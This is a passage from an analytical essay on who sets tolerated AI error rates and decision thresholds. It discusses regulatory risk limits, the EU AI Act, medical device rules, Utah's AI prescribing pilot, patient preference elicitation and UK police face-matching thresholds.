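Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have set limits on acceptable risk in three ways. Some compared the risk with those people already accept, for example by driving, or with those society accepts from an industry with similar benefits. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Few have systematically compared costs and benefits. The maritime industry did, but it borrowed aviation's exchange rate between benefits and deaths and used company revenues to estimate the benefits.

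Regulators agree much less about large accidents. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A UK commission accepts one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss federal office rejects one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Different benefits could justify some of this gap, but probably not a factor of a thousand. A number that has been in the law for decades may never have been carefully derived.

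According to Koessler and colleagues, a regulator that wants to derive a limit for AI faces three trade-offs. First, it has to weigh harms against benefits, since larger benefits justify a looser limit. Second, it has to decide how much the cost of reducing the risk should count. It can loosen the limit where safety is expensive, or set a fixed ceiling and consider costs only below it, as the ALARP approach does. Third, because all these quantities are uncertain, it has to balance the risk of blocking useful systems against the risk of letting harmful ones through. It may therefore want a margin of safety that grows with the severity of the harm. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years but one with a hundred deaths only once in ten million years, so the allowed probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

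The clinic's cost ratio already includes the benefit of an automatic reply, which is the deferral it avoids. The failure probability, δ, covers only a small part of the uncertainty, because it leaves out how unsure the clinic is about the harm a wrong reply does.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The clinic's assistant could well fall into the second group if it advises patients about symptoms.

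Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible and to control the ones they cannot eliminate. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider does, because it runs the risk management system.

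The same article comes closest to addressing α in its rule on testing, which requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A vendor that wrote down a selective error limit with δ = 0.10 before testing would fit this description whether the limit was 5% or 20%.

Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no figure, but it requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. A clinic that buys an assistant would therefore learn how accurate the vendor found it to be, but not necessarily the error rate at which the vendor would have withheld it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The state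 of the art is a weak guide on its own, because it reflects what systems can do, not what patients can tolerate. An assistant that gets a fifth of dosage questions wrong may be the best on the market and still be unfit to answer them.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the provider has to decide, using the example of software that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles. One app advertised 99.8% accuracy, which means little because melanoma, like a failing radiotherapy plan, is rare. The provider has to choose a better metric and then the level the software must reach, which depends on its purpose. Software that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist should do better than dermatologists, but a lower level may be enough if it only adds to what a general practitioner already does. Providers must justify their metrics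 in the technical documentation and report accuracy for relevant groups of people, but in most cases they assess their own compliance. National authorities monitor systems after they reach the market.

Legal scholars have tried to define "acceptable" more precisely. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable. They wanted the law to refer to reasonableness and to costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act through proportionality and the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. This is a sensible way to read a vague phrase, but in the nuclear industry ALARP operates below a risk ceiling set by the regulator. The AI Act sets no such ceiling,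 so a provider could argue that a high risk is acceptable because reducing it would be expensive.

#### Harmonised standards

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that does is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the draft standard for Article 15, prEN 18229-2, to cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document, but not how accurate a system must be. Standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions, and researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many fields.

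A vendor that follows such a standard could show that it used an orderly procedure to choose its 5%, but it would still have chosen that number itself.

#### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments proposed in 2025 and adopted in July 2026 postponed them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason given for the delay is that the standards are late, though they are unlikely to set numerical thresholds.

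Types of system already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the clinic's vendor starts selling its assistant in early 2028, that version may therefore never have to meet Article 15, unless the clinic is part of a public authority.

The amendments may also reduce the duties for products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product safety law that protects people at least as well can apply instead of Articles 9 to 15. Device rules may then govern acceptable risk for medical devices again.

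### Medical devices

Rules for medical devices mostly leave the tolerated error rate to the manufacturer. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and compare the results with the criteria, but it does not specify an acceptable level. Two manufacturers of similar AI assistants could both follow the standard and accept very different rates of wrong replies.

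A manufacturer of a new diagnostic device usually sets performance goals, which are numbers the device has to beat, before its main study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews both the goals and the results. Because the manufacturer sets the goals in advance, it can't decide afterward that a disappointing result was good enough.

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The goals for the device were a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) of 85% and a specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears) of 82.5%. In the trial behind the authorisation, it reached 87.2% and 90.7%. It abstains when the photographs are too poor, and it returned a result for about 96% of patients.

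Having two goals rules out some devices that a single limit on the overall error rate would allow. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A device that only just meets both goals misses 15 of those 100 and needlessly refers about 158 healthy patients, so it gets about 17% of all patients wrong. A single limit of 17% would also allow a device that missed all 100 patients with the disease.

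The trial required less certainty than learn-then-test that the device's true sensitivity met the goal. The observed sensitivity exceeded the goal, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could easily have been below the goal. If the clinic had set α at 15% for missed disease and δ at 0.10, the device would have failed learn-then-test. A regulator that sets a performance goal also has to decide how sure it wants to be that the system meets it.

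### The Utah prescribing pilot

A regulator can also control a system by fixing how much a human checks. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

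The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a twelve-month contract, and two state agencies are parties to it. The office cannot grant such an agreement alone and must work with the agency that regulates the profession, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agreement's clauses on scope, capability and safeguards set no error limit. They require an effective plan to monitor and minimise risks, and they bind Nolla to the safety measures and testing protocols in its own proposal, which forms part of the contract. The agreement also provides for statistical validation. If the pilot has a numerical limit, it would have to come from the validation requirements or the company's proposal.

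The reported review stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated, not on how many mistakes the physicians found. If a physician finds no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the clinic's kind of calculation shows with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 3%, and after 500 without a mistake, below 0.6%. But an AI that got ten of the first 100 prescriptions wrong would still go on to its 101st patient unless the company or the state stepped in.

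The weekly sample is the weakest check. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, the physician would find no mistakes in about four weeks out of five. Such a sample may be enough for acne, where the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but it would be a poor safeguard for drugs that can kill.

Utah had earlier approved a pilot in which another company's AI, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Here the company supplied the number, which measures agreement with doctors, who can also be wrong, and doesn't separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones.

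The Nolla agreement has one other control that needs no error limit, which is that the company may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. If Nolla had to pay for all the harm its errors cause, it would have a financial reason to weigh errors against deferrals as Chow's rule does, counting patients' losses. This works only to the extent that patients notice the harm, trace it to the AI and claim for it. Many won't, especially when the harm is a rash that takes a few weeks longer to clear.

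### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can't calculate an error rate for every use, because they don't know what their customers will do with the models. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models therefore concentrates on large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Developers of the most advanced models have to set their own criteria for accepting each of these risks, usually tiers of capability, such as how much a model could help a novice make a weapon. They also have to justify the criteria, include a safety margin and explain how they will decide whether to go ahead.

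Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate, but following the code, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of compliance.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the harm it may cause. They argue that risk thresholds are better justified, because a capability may be harmless if few people want to misuse it or if society is well defended. But capabilities are much easier to test. They propose starting with a risk threshold, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly probability of a successful biological attack. The developer then maps the steps by which a model could contribute to such an attack and estimates the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold that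 triggers extra safety measures.

They argue that as long as the estimates are unreliable, risk thresholds should inform companies' decisions without determining them. For example, a threshold could require further tests or a report to the board or the regulator.

### Whether the law should state a number

Legal regimes differ in who names the limit, who checks it and what the public gets to see:

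| Regime | Who names the limit | Who checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Regulator | Regulator | The limit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Declared accuracy, for those who get the instructions |
| ISO 14971 | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, and outside assessors for riskier devices | Usually nothing |
| FDA performance goals | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review | FDA | Often the goals and results, after the decision |
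| Utah pilot | State and company, for the amount of review | Physicians and the state | The stages of review |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer and the EU's AI Office | At most a summary |

The AI regimes in the table rely heavily on numbers that companies choose. One argument for setting a number by law is that buyers could then compare systems. If one vendor declares a joint error rate of 4% and another a selective error rate of 6%, the clinic can't tell which assistant is safer without knowing their answer rates. A law that set both the measure and the limit would solve this. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help companies and regulators spend their safety budgets consistently across different dangers.

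The other main argument is accountability. A company that judges its own results has an incentive to find them acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes this harder. Patients, courts and journalists can also hold the company to that limit. Where the law sets no standard, as in many places for the accuracy of police face matching, nobody can show that a system breaks one. A numerical limit need not stifle innovation, because the company can choose how to meet it.

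#### Different uses need different limits

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work for the Act, given the variety of high-risk systems. They are right that no single threshold would suit all of them. An error rate that is harmless in sorting job applications for a second reading would be intolerable in clearing radiotherapy plans. But regulators could set separate limits for narrow tasks, like the goals for IDx-DR, which applied to one disease, one kind of patient and one role for the device, though they would have to write a great many of these limits and update them as systems improve.

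This reply is much weaker for general-purpose models. The law would have to specify which consequences count. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company could be held responsible.

#### Companies may game the number

A limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and with α they can do so by deferring at random, using lenient graders or rescaling the loss. Regulators can prevent some of this by limiting the selective error rate, requiring a minimum answer rate, specifying the loss, and testing the system on cases the vendor has never seen. Koessler and colleagues also suggest using external assessors and having a different assessor handle each step of a risk estimate, so that no one person can steer the result.

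A legal limit can do harm even when everybody is honest. Conformal risk control tends to use up its limit, so a legal limit of 5% would lead to error rates close to 5%, even at clinics that could have reached 2% at little cost. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") addresses this well, because the law would set a ceiling and also require operators to reduce errors below it wherever they could do so at reasonable cost. Critics call ALARP vague, and it would bring back some of the judgment that the number was supposed to replace. Still, a dispute about whether a clinic could reasonably have gone from 5% to 2% is narrower than one about what "acceptable" means.

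#### Regulators may lack the data

Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating risk the main weakness of risk thresholds for advanced AI. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Very low limits are also impossible to check by observation alone. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight-hours, an airline would need about three billion hours without one.

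The clinic's situation is different because a few thousand labelled replies, less than a month's worth, can establish an error limit of a fraction of a percent. The vendor has these data or could collect them, so a regulator mainly needs the power to demand them and somebody independent to label a sample. This makes a legal limit far more practical for frequent, small errors than for rare catastrophes. The regulator can't learn from these data how often a wrong reply leads to serious harm, which it would need to know to connect an error limit to an acceptable risk.

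Even with perfect data, a regulator would have to decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a night spent waiting for the nurse. Koessler and colleagues accept that people will disagree about such questions, but point out that companies already answer them implicitly whenever they release a system. They think regulators should answer them instead, because regulators have more legitimacy and because companies do not bear all the harm their systems cause. Regulators can also consult the public about what risks it would accept, as US nuclear regulators did when they set their safety goals in 1983.

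## Asking the people who bear the errors

Most patients could say whether a wrong reply is worse than waiting overnight for the nurse, and roughly how much worse, even though few could say what α should be. If the clinic asks the question in a suitable form, it can turn the answer into a threshold.

### From answers to thresholds

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living in poorer health for certain and a gamble between normal health and death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference. The clinic could adapt this by offering patients a choice between a reply from the assistant now, with a 1% chance that it is wrong, and a reply from the nurse tomorrow, then raising the 1% step by step. If a patient switches to the nurse at 5%, a wrong reply is 20 times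 as bad for that patient as a deferral, so by Chow's rule the limit on the chance of error for any single message is 5%. In the clinic's calibration data, 3.5% of the answers added by lowering the threshold to 0.90 were wrong, as were 6.0% of those added by lowering it further to 0.85. The clinic should therefore use 0.90.

The clinic could also show patients its menu of thresholds and ask them to rank them. Suppose a patient likes 0.80 best. Going from 0.85 to 0.80 avoided 100 deferrals in calibration and added 8 wrong replies, so this patient thinks a wrong reply is at most 12.5 times as bad as a deferral. By the earlier calculation, preferring 0.80 to 0.70 means the patient also thinks a wrong reply is at least 6.4 times as bad. The ranking gives the clinic a threshold immediately, and the range remains useful if the clinic later buys a different assistant.

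Or patients could name a limit directly, such as two wrong replies in every hundred sent. This limit is a selective α, which the clinic can use unchanged in learn-then-test. But a patient who doesn't know that fewer errors mean longer waits has no reason to name any number above zero, and with a limit of zero the assistant answers nothing.

### The case against built-in thresholds

In 2022 Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel, Abhinav Jha and Anya Plutynski argued that developers should not build decision thresholds into diagnostic AI. Their main example is breast screening, where software estimates the probability of cancer from a mammogram and recommends further tests if it exceeds a threshold chosen by the programmers. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, and a higher one causes more missed cancers. Some women fear a missed cancer most, while others badly want to avoid needless surgery.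 Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the argument, suggests that a patient averse to treatment might want a threshold of 90% or more. Any single threshold conflicts with some women's preferences, and a doctor who sees only the recommendation can't tell whose.

Birch and his co-authors propose two alternatives. The software could give the doctor the probability, so that doctor and patient can set the threshold together. Or the patient could fill in a questionnaire about risk, like those financial advisers use, and the software could tailor its recommendation to the answers. In both cases a doctor still reads the scan. They had surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States, and most respondents were comfortable with AI only if there was also a human reader.

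One objection, noted by Yu and colleagues, is that eliciting values from each patient is slow. But a patient could fill in the questionnaire once, and in many cases the answers would not change the decision. In the earlier example with evenly spread error probabilities, any cost ratio between 0.05 and 0.20 gives the same decision for 70% of messages.

Patients' poor understanding is a harder problem. Many have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed them, and some have no preference about it. Birch and his co-authors accept this and want patients to be properly informed, with a sensible default for anyone who has no view or declines to give one. That default is itself a built-in threshold, and it will apply in most cases if few patients complete the questionnaire.

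Personal thresholds also mean that two women with identical scans may get different advice. This seems fair if they want different things, since doctors already vary treatment for that reason. It is less fair if their answers about tolerable error depend on schooling. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) found that more educated participants minded a 20% error rate less. Thresholds based on such answers would give more educated patients more AI decisions and more AI errors, whether or not the difference in answers reflected what they valued.

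### Choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, participants repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. When two of the features are harms, the ratio of their weights shows how much of one harm participants would accept to avoid a unit of the other.

In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked each of 1,018 people in the UK nine such questions. Each question offered two screening programmes for an unnamed cancer, or no screening. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025) put twelve similar questions to 250 women aged 40 to 80. These women would accept 205 false alarms, or 2.59 missed cancers, to prevent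 one death, so they considered one missed cancer as bad as about 79 false alarms. The estimates from Dennison and colleagues imply only 9 to 15 false alarms per missed cancer, given as a range because the published figures are rounded.

| | Unnamed cancer | Ovarian cancer |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms shown, per 10,000 people screened | 2,000 to 5,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Missed cancers shown, per 10,000 people screened | 10 to 500 | 3 to 20 |
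| False alarms as bad as one missed cancer | 9 to 15 | 79 |
| Chance of cancer that justifies more tests | 6% to 10% | 1.25% |

The last row follows from the one above it. If a missed cancer is k times as bad as a false alarm, more tests are worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 1/(k + 1).

Women may fear a missed ovarian cancer more. The gap may also come partly from the options offered, which went up to 500 missed cancers in the first experiment but only 20 in the second. If people react mainly to how close a number is to the top of the range they have seen, one more missed cancer will seem much worse when the maximum is 20. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap this explains.

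Neither figure is ready for use in screening software, because both experiments counted deaths separately. The weight on a missed cancer covers false reassurance and delay, but not the chance of dying. Even after a well-run experiment, someone must still supply medical facts such as how often a missed cancer leads to a death that screening would have prevented. If one in ten does, then with the estimates from Dennison and colleagues, a missed cancer is as bad as about 25 false alarms, and the threshold for more tests falls to about 4%.

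Many participants did not trade one harm against another. In the analysis by Dennison and colleagues, about two thirds mostly chose screening whatever the numbers, and would probably have chosen it even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. Only about a quarter clearly weighed benefits against harms. Between 63% and 80% found the task difficult, depending on how the researchers recruited them. A ratio calculated from everyone's answers is therefore a poor measure of what the largest group wanted.

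#### Attitudes to deferral

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, come closest to asking about a system that answers some cases and defers the rest. In one of their options, specialists would examine only the mammograms that the AI had not classed as very low risk. The 802 Australian participants would have needed their results 21 days sooner to accept this option over two specialists who both see the AI's results, but the current wait is only 14 days. They would have accepted one specialist and one AI for results 10 days sooner.

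Clinton and colleagues asked readers of a UK charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of deciding whether to repeat treatment for eye disease. The options varied in their error rate (5%, 10% or 20%) and in whether a human, an AI or nobody checked the decision. Judging by their average scores, the 181 people who finished preferred a 20% error rate with a human checker to a 5% error rate with no checker. Some may have assumed that the checker would catch the errors, which would make this preference sensible.

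The scores also fell almost as much when the error rate rose from 5% to 10% as when it rose from 10% to 20%. Chow's rule counts every error equally, so under that rule the second drop should have been twice as large as the first.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether people want human involvement mainly because AI makes mistakes. If so, they should want it more as the error rate rises. Involving a human made applicants more likely to choose a system, by 28.5 percentage points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. An operator who removes the human in exchange for a lower α may therefore be making a trade people don't want. Accuracy still matters, though. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments and found that effectiveness was the most important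 feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI.

### Stated limits on error

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three tasks, including triage of patients with chest pain, and how well humans currently perform each one. Respondents stated how many missed cases and how many needless referrals of healthy people they would accept from an AI. Both groups wanted the AI to do better than humans on every task. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, many members of the public wanted no missed cases of chest pain, while doctors accepted a small margin of error.

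An AI can meet a limit of zero missed cases by sending everyone to hospital, as Rasmus Arvidsson points out. Asking about needless referrals as well makes this tradeoff visible, which is an advantage over asking for one error rate. But only 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied, and stating two limits does not force anyone to choose between them, even though there may be no available system that meets both.

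Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled their colleagues after a new AI for knee X-rays misjudged its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital. On average, the 44 staff in the analysis would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans. In an earlier study, the AI had been wrong 13% of the time, and human readers had error rates of 10% to 14% on a simpler version of the task. The staff's limits would have ruled out the AI and perhaps some of the human readers. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted AI to match the best-performing dermatologist, which is a higher standard than nearly all dermatologists meet.

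A stricter error limit for AI may be reasonable, because one faulty model can repeat its mistake in a thousand clinics and staff can't question it afterwards as they would a colleague. But a stricter limit can still leave patients worse off if the nurse who takes the deferred cases makes more mistakes on them than the assistant would have.

Stated limits also vary with the setting. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), respondents said they wanted more accuracy from AI tools at work than in private life. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI an average rating of 95 when it found everyone, 66 when it missed people in plausible ways and 53 when its misses were implausible. An undetected person is in the same danger either way, so the ratings seem to reflect both the harm and how incompetent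 the AI looks. Patients' ratings of the clinic's errors may too.

### Comparing systems and observing decisions

Metric elicitation infers a person's loss function from their answers to questions, which often ask them to compare two systems. Suppose a patient thinks a wrong reply is somewhere between 1 and 100 times as bad as a deferral. The clinic shows them two versions of the assistant, one of which makes 10 more wrong replies and 100 fewer deferrals. The patient's ratio is below 10 if they prefer that version and above 10 if they reject it. Each later comparison divides the remaining range, and five consistent answers narrow the ratio to within about 15%. The method is quick, but one careless answer at the start permanently rules out the correct half of the range. In the experiment by Pearce and colleagues, 26% of participants answered differently when asked the same question twice.

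Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, object that people find it hard to judge such comparisons in the abstract, and instead infer the weights from real decisions. If an emergency doctor treats patients for a heart attack whenever its probability is above 10%, the doctor implicitly considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment. Laidlaw and Russell proved that clear-cut cases provide no information about these weights, because every sensible doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack. Estimating the weights precisely takes many decisions near the doctor's threshold, and doubling the precision takes about twice as many.

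The clinic could record which of the assistant's drafts its nurses are willing to send unchecked. To interpret those choices, it would need to know how likely each draft was to contain an error. Even then, it would learn how the nurses weigh errors, not how the patients do.

### A public survey of what a car should see

*What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) asked the public how heavily a self-driving car's vision system should weigh each kind of error. Such a system usually labels each part of an image with the most probable category, which treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than the reverse. If overlooking a person is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should instead assume a person is there whenever the probability is above about 0.1%.

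The 520 participants gave 5,045 answers between June 2019 and November 2020. Each saw street scenes with one object marked and rated, on a scale from 1 to 1,000,000, how much worse mistaking that object for something else would be than confusing a car with a bus. Chan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer as a passenger in the car or as somebody outside it. Participants rated mistaking a person for road at about 55,000 from the passenger's perspective and 324,000 from outside. Women rated this mistake at about 450,000 and men at about 40,000.

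Chan and colleagues then used the average weights in an existing vision model and counted the people it overlooked within braking distance at 50 km/h:

| Source of the weights | People overlooked |
|---|---|
| Standard rule, all errors equal | 745 |
| Participants answering from outside the car | 607 |
| Women | 599 |
| Men | 550 |
| Participants answering as passengers | 534 |

Every set of public weights did better than the standard rule, but with somewhat more false detections of people. The weights from the groups that gave the highest scores to overlooking a person made the car overlook more people than the comparison groups' weights did. Those groups had also given higher scores to false detections, and only the relative sizes of the scores affect what the car detects. The participants could not have known this from the sliders. On average they rated the survey as challenging, and one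 wrote of having "struggled to empathize with an AI". An elicitation should therefore show people what their answers would lead to and let them revise.

### Combining answers that disagree

Suppose the clinic's patients fall into three groups of equal size. They think a wrong reply is 100, 20 and 5 times as bad as a deferral, so their limits on a single case are 1%, 5% and 20%. If each group had its own assistant with the thresholds in the clinic's calibration table, the first group's would answer nothing, the second's would use 0.90 and the third's 0.70. With one assistant for everybody, the result depends on how the clinic combines the answers:

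| Rule | Limit on a single case | Threshold | Messages answered per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the ratios (41.7) | 2.4% | 0.95 | about 2,000 |
| Take the median | 5% | 0.90 | about 4,000 |
| Average the limits | 8.7% | 0.80 | about 6,000 |

The two averages differ because they rest on different assumptions about how one person's harm compares with another's. Averaging the ratios treats a deferral as equally bad for everyone, which implies that the first group suffers far more from a wrong reply than the third. Averaging the limits treats a wrong reply as equally bad for everyone, which implies that the third group suffers far more from waiting than the first. The answers fit both assumptions equally well because each person compared only their own two harms.

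People can also skew the averages by exaggerating. If the first group says 1,000 instead of 100, the average ratio gives a limit of 0.3% and the assistant answers nothing. If the third group says that a wrong reply is no worse than a deferral, the average of the limits rises to 35%. The median stays at 5% in both cases. A 5% limit would also win a vote, since two of the three groups prefer it to any lower limit and two prefer it to any higher one. The median is a reasonable default, but it ignores how strongly the other groups feel. If the first group sincerely believed that a wrong reply was 10,000 times as bad as a wait, the limit would still be 5%.

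Separate thresholds avoid some of this. The clinic could send the first group's messages to the nurse and let the assistant answer more of the third group's. But the groups share a nurse, so the cautious patients lengthen everyone else's wait, and the clinic still has to decide how much of the nurse's time each group may use.

Discussion may bring the groups closer together. Pearce and colleagues found three classes of participants (40%, 42% and 18%) with quite different views of AI, and suggest that a citizens' jury could help people agree on a policy. A community can also set its own threshold, as some Wikipedia communities do. Yu and colleagues caution that a group's decision may not reflect what its individual members want.

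### How far to rely on the answers

With the clinic's calibration data, any ratio from 17 to 28 leads to the same threshold, 0.90, but the results of the two cancer experiments differed by much more than that. A ratio of 11 would lead the clinic to a threshold of 0.80 and about 6,000 answers a month, while a ratio of 79 would lead it to switch the assistant off. Before relying on a number, the clinic should ask the question in at least two ways, with different ranges, and repeat some questions to check that people answer consistently. If they don't, the clinic has learned only a range, and it can cap its regret as before.

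People may also choose differently in a survey than in real life. Dennison and colleagues used their participants' choices to predict that between 9% and 50% of people would attend a programme like breast screening, but about 70% do in England. They predicted 78% to 87% for colorectal screening, and the actual figure is 72%. Real decisions involve habits, trust and a letter from the health service, none of which were part of the experiment.

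Some of the people affected never answer surveys. Of the 374 who began the survey by Clinton and colleagues, 193 did not complete it, and poor sight may have been one reason. Online surveys leave out people without internet access, who may also be least able to correct a wrong reply by looking elsewhere. Some people who bear the errors are not patients, such as a daughter who gives her father the wrong dose on the assistant's advice. Asking participants to imagine being somebody else, as Chan and colleagues did, is a poor substitute for asking that person, though the sixfold difference between passengers and outsiders shows that point of view matters.

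A patient who says that a wrong reply is 20 times as bad as a wait has only compared two harms, so even a perfect survey would not amount to consent. The first of the three groups would have refused every reply they get under the median rule, though this doesn't settle whether bearing the harm gives them a right to decide. To get something closer to consent, the clinic could tell patients that an assistant may answer, give its error rate and let them choose the nurse instead. Job applicants valued an opt-out about as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. An opt-out would also show the clinic how many patients choose to wait when the wait is real, which a questionnaire cannot do.

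## Who set the threshold in deployed systems

Operators of deployed systems mostly set a score threshold directly instead of calculating it from a tolerated error rate α, so they have no conformal guarantee about the error rate. Police forces, Wikipedia communities and AI laboratories all run such systems, and their decisions still show who controls the threshold in practice and why they change it.

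### Police face matching in the United Kingdom

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the closest ones that score above a threshold, or abstains if none does. A trained operator compares the returned faces with the picture and passes any match to an investigating officer, who checks it again. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month and treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

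The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The ministry received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use internal police documents to describe what happened next. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that wrong matches were more likely for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

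At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that means 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. In its documents, the council acknowledges that the change greatly reduced the bias, but also records complaints that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

These percentages don't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person.

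#### Error rates by group

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the error rates at five thresholds. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors, extras or police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the volunteer was in the database, and the software should have returned the right person. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not there, so anybody it returned was a false match. The last seven columns show how often that happened:

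| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
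| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system would have met a 3% limit on the average false match rate even though its rate for Black women was 9.9%, about a hundred times the rate for White women. At 0.70, the ratio between the two groups' rates falls to about five, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. Judged by the ratio alone, the loosest threshold would therefore seem the fairest.

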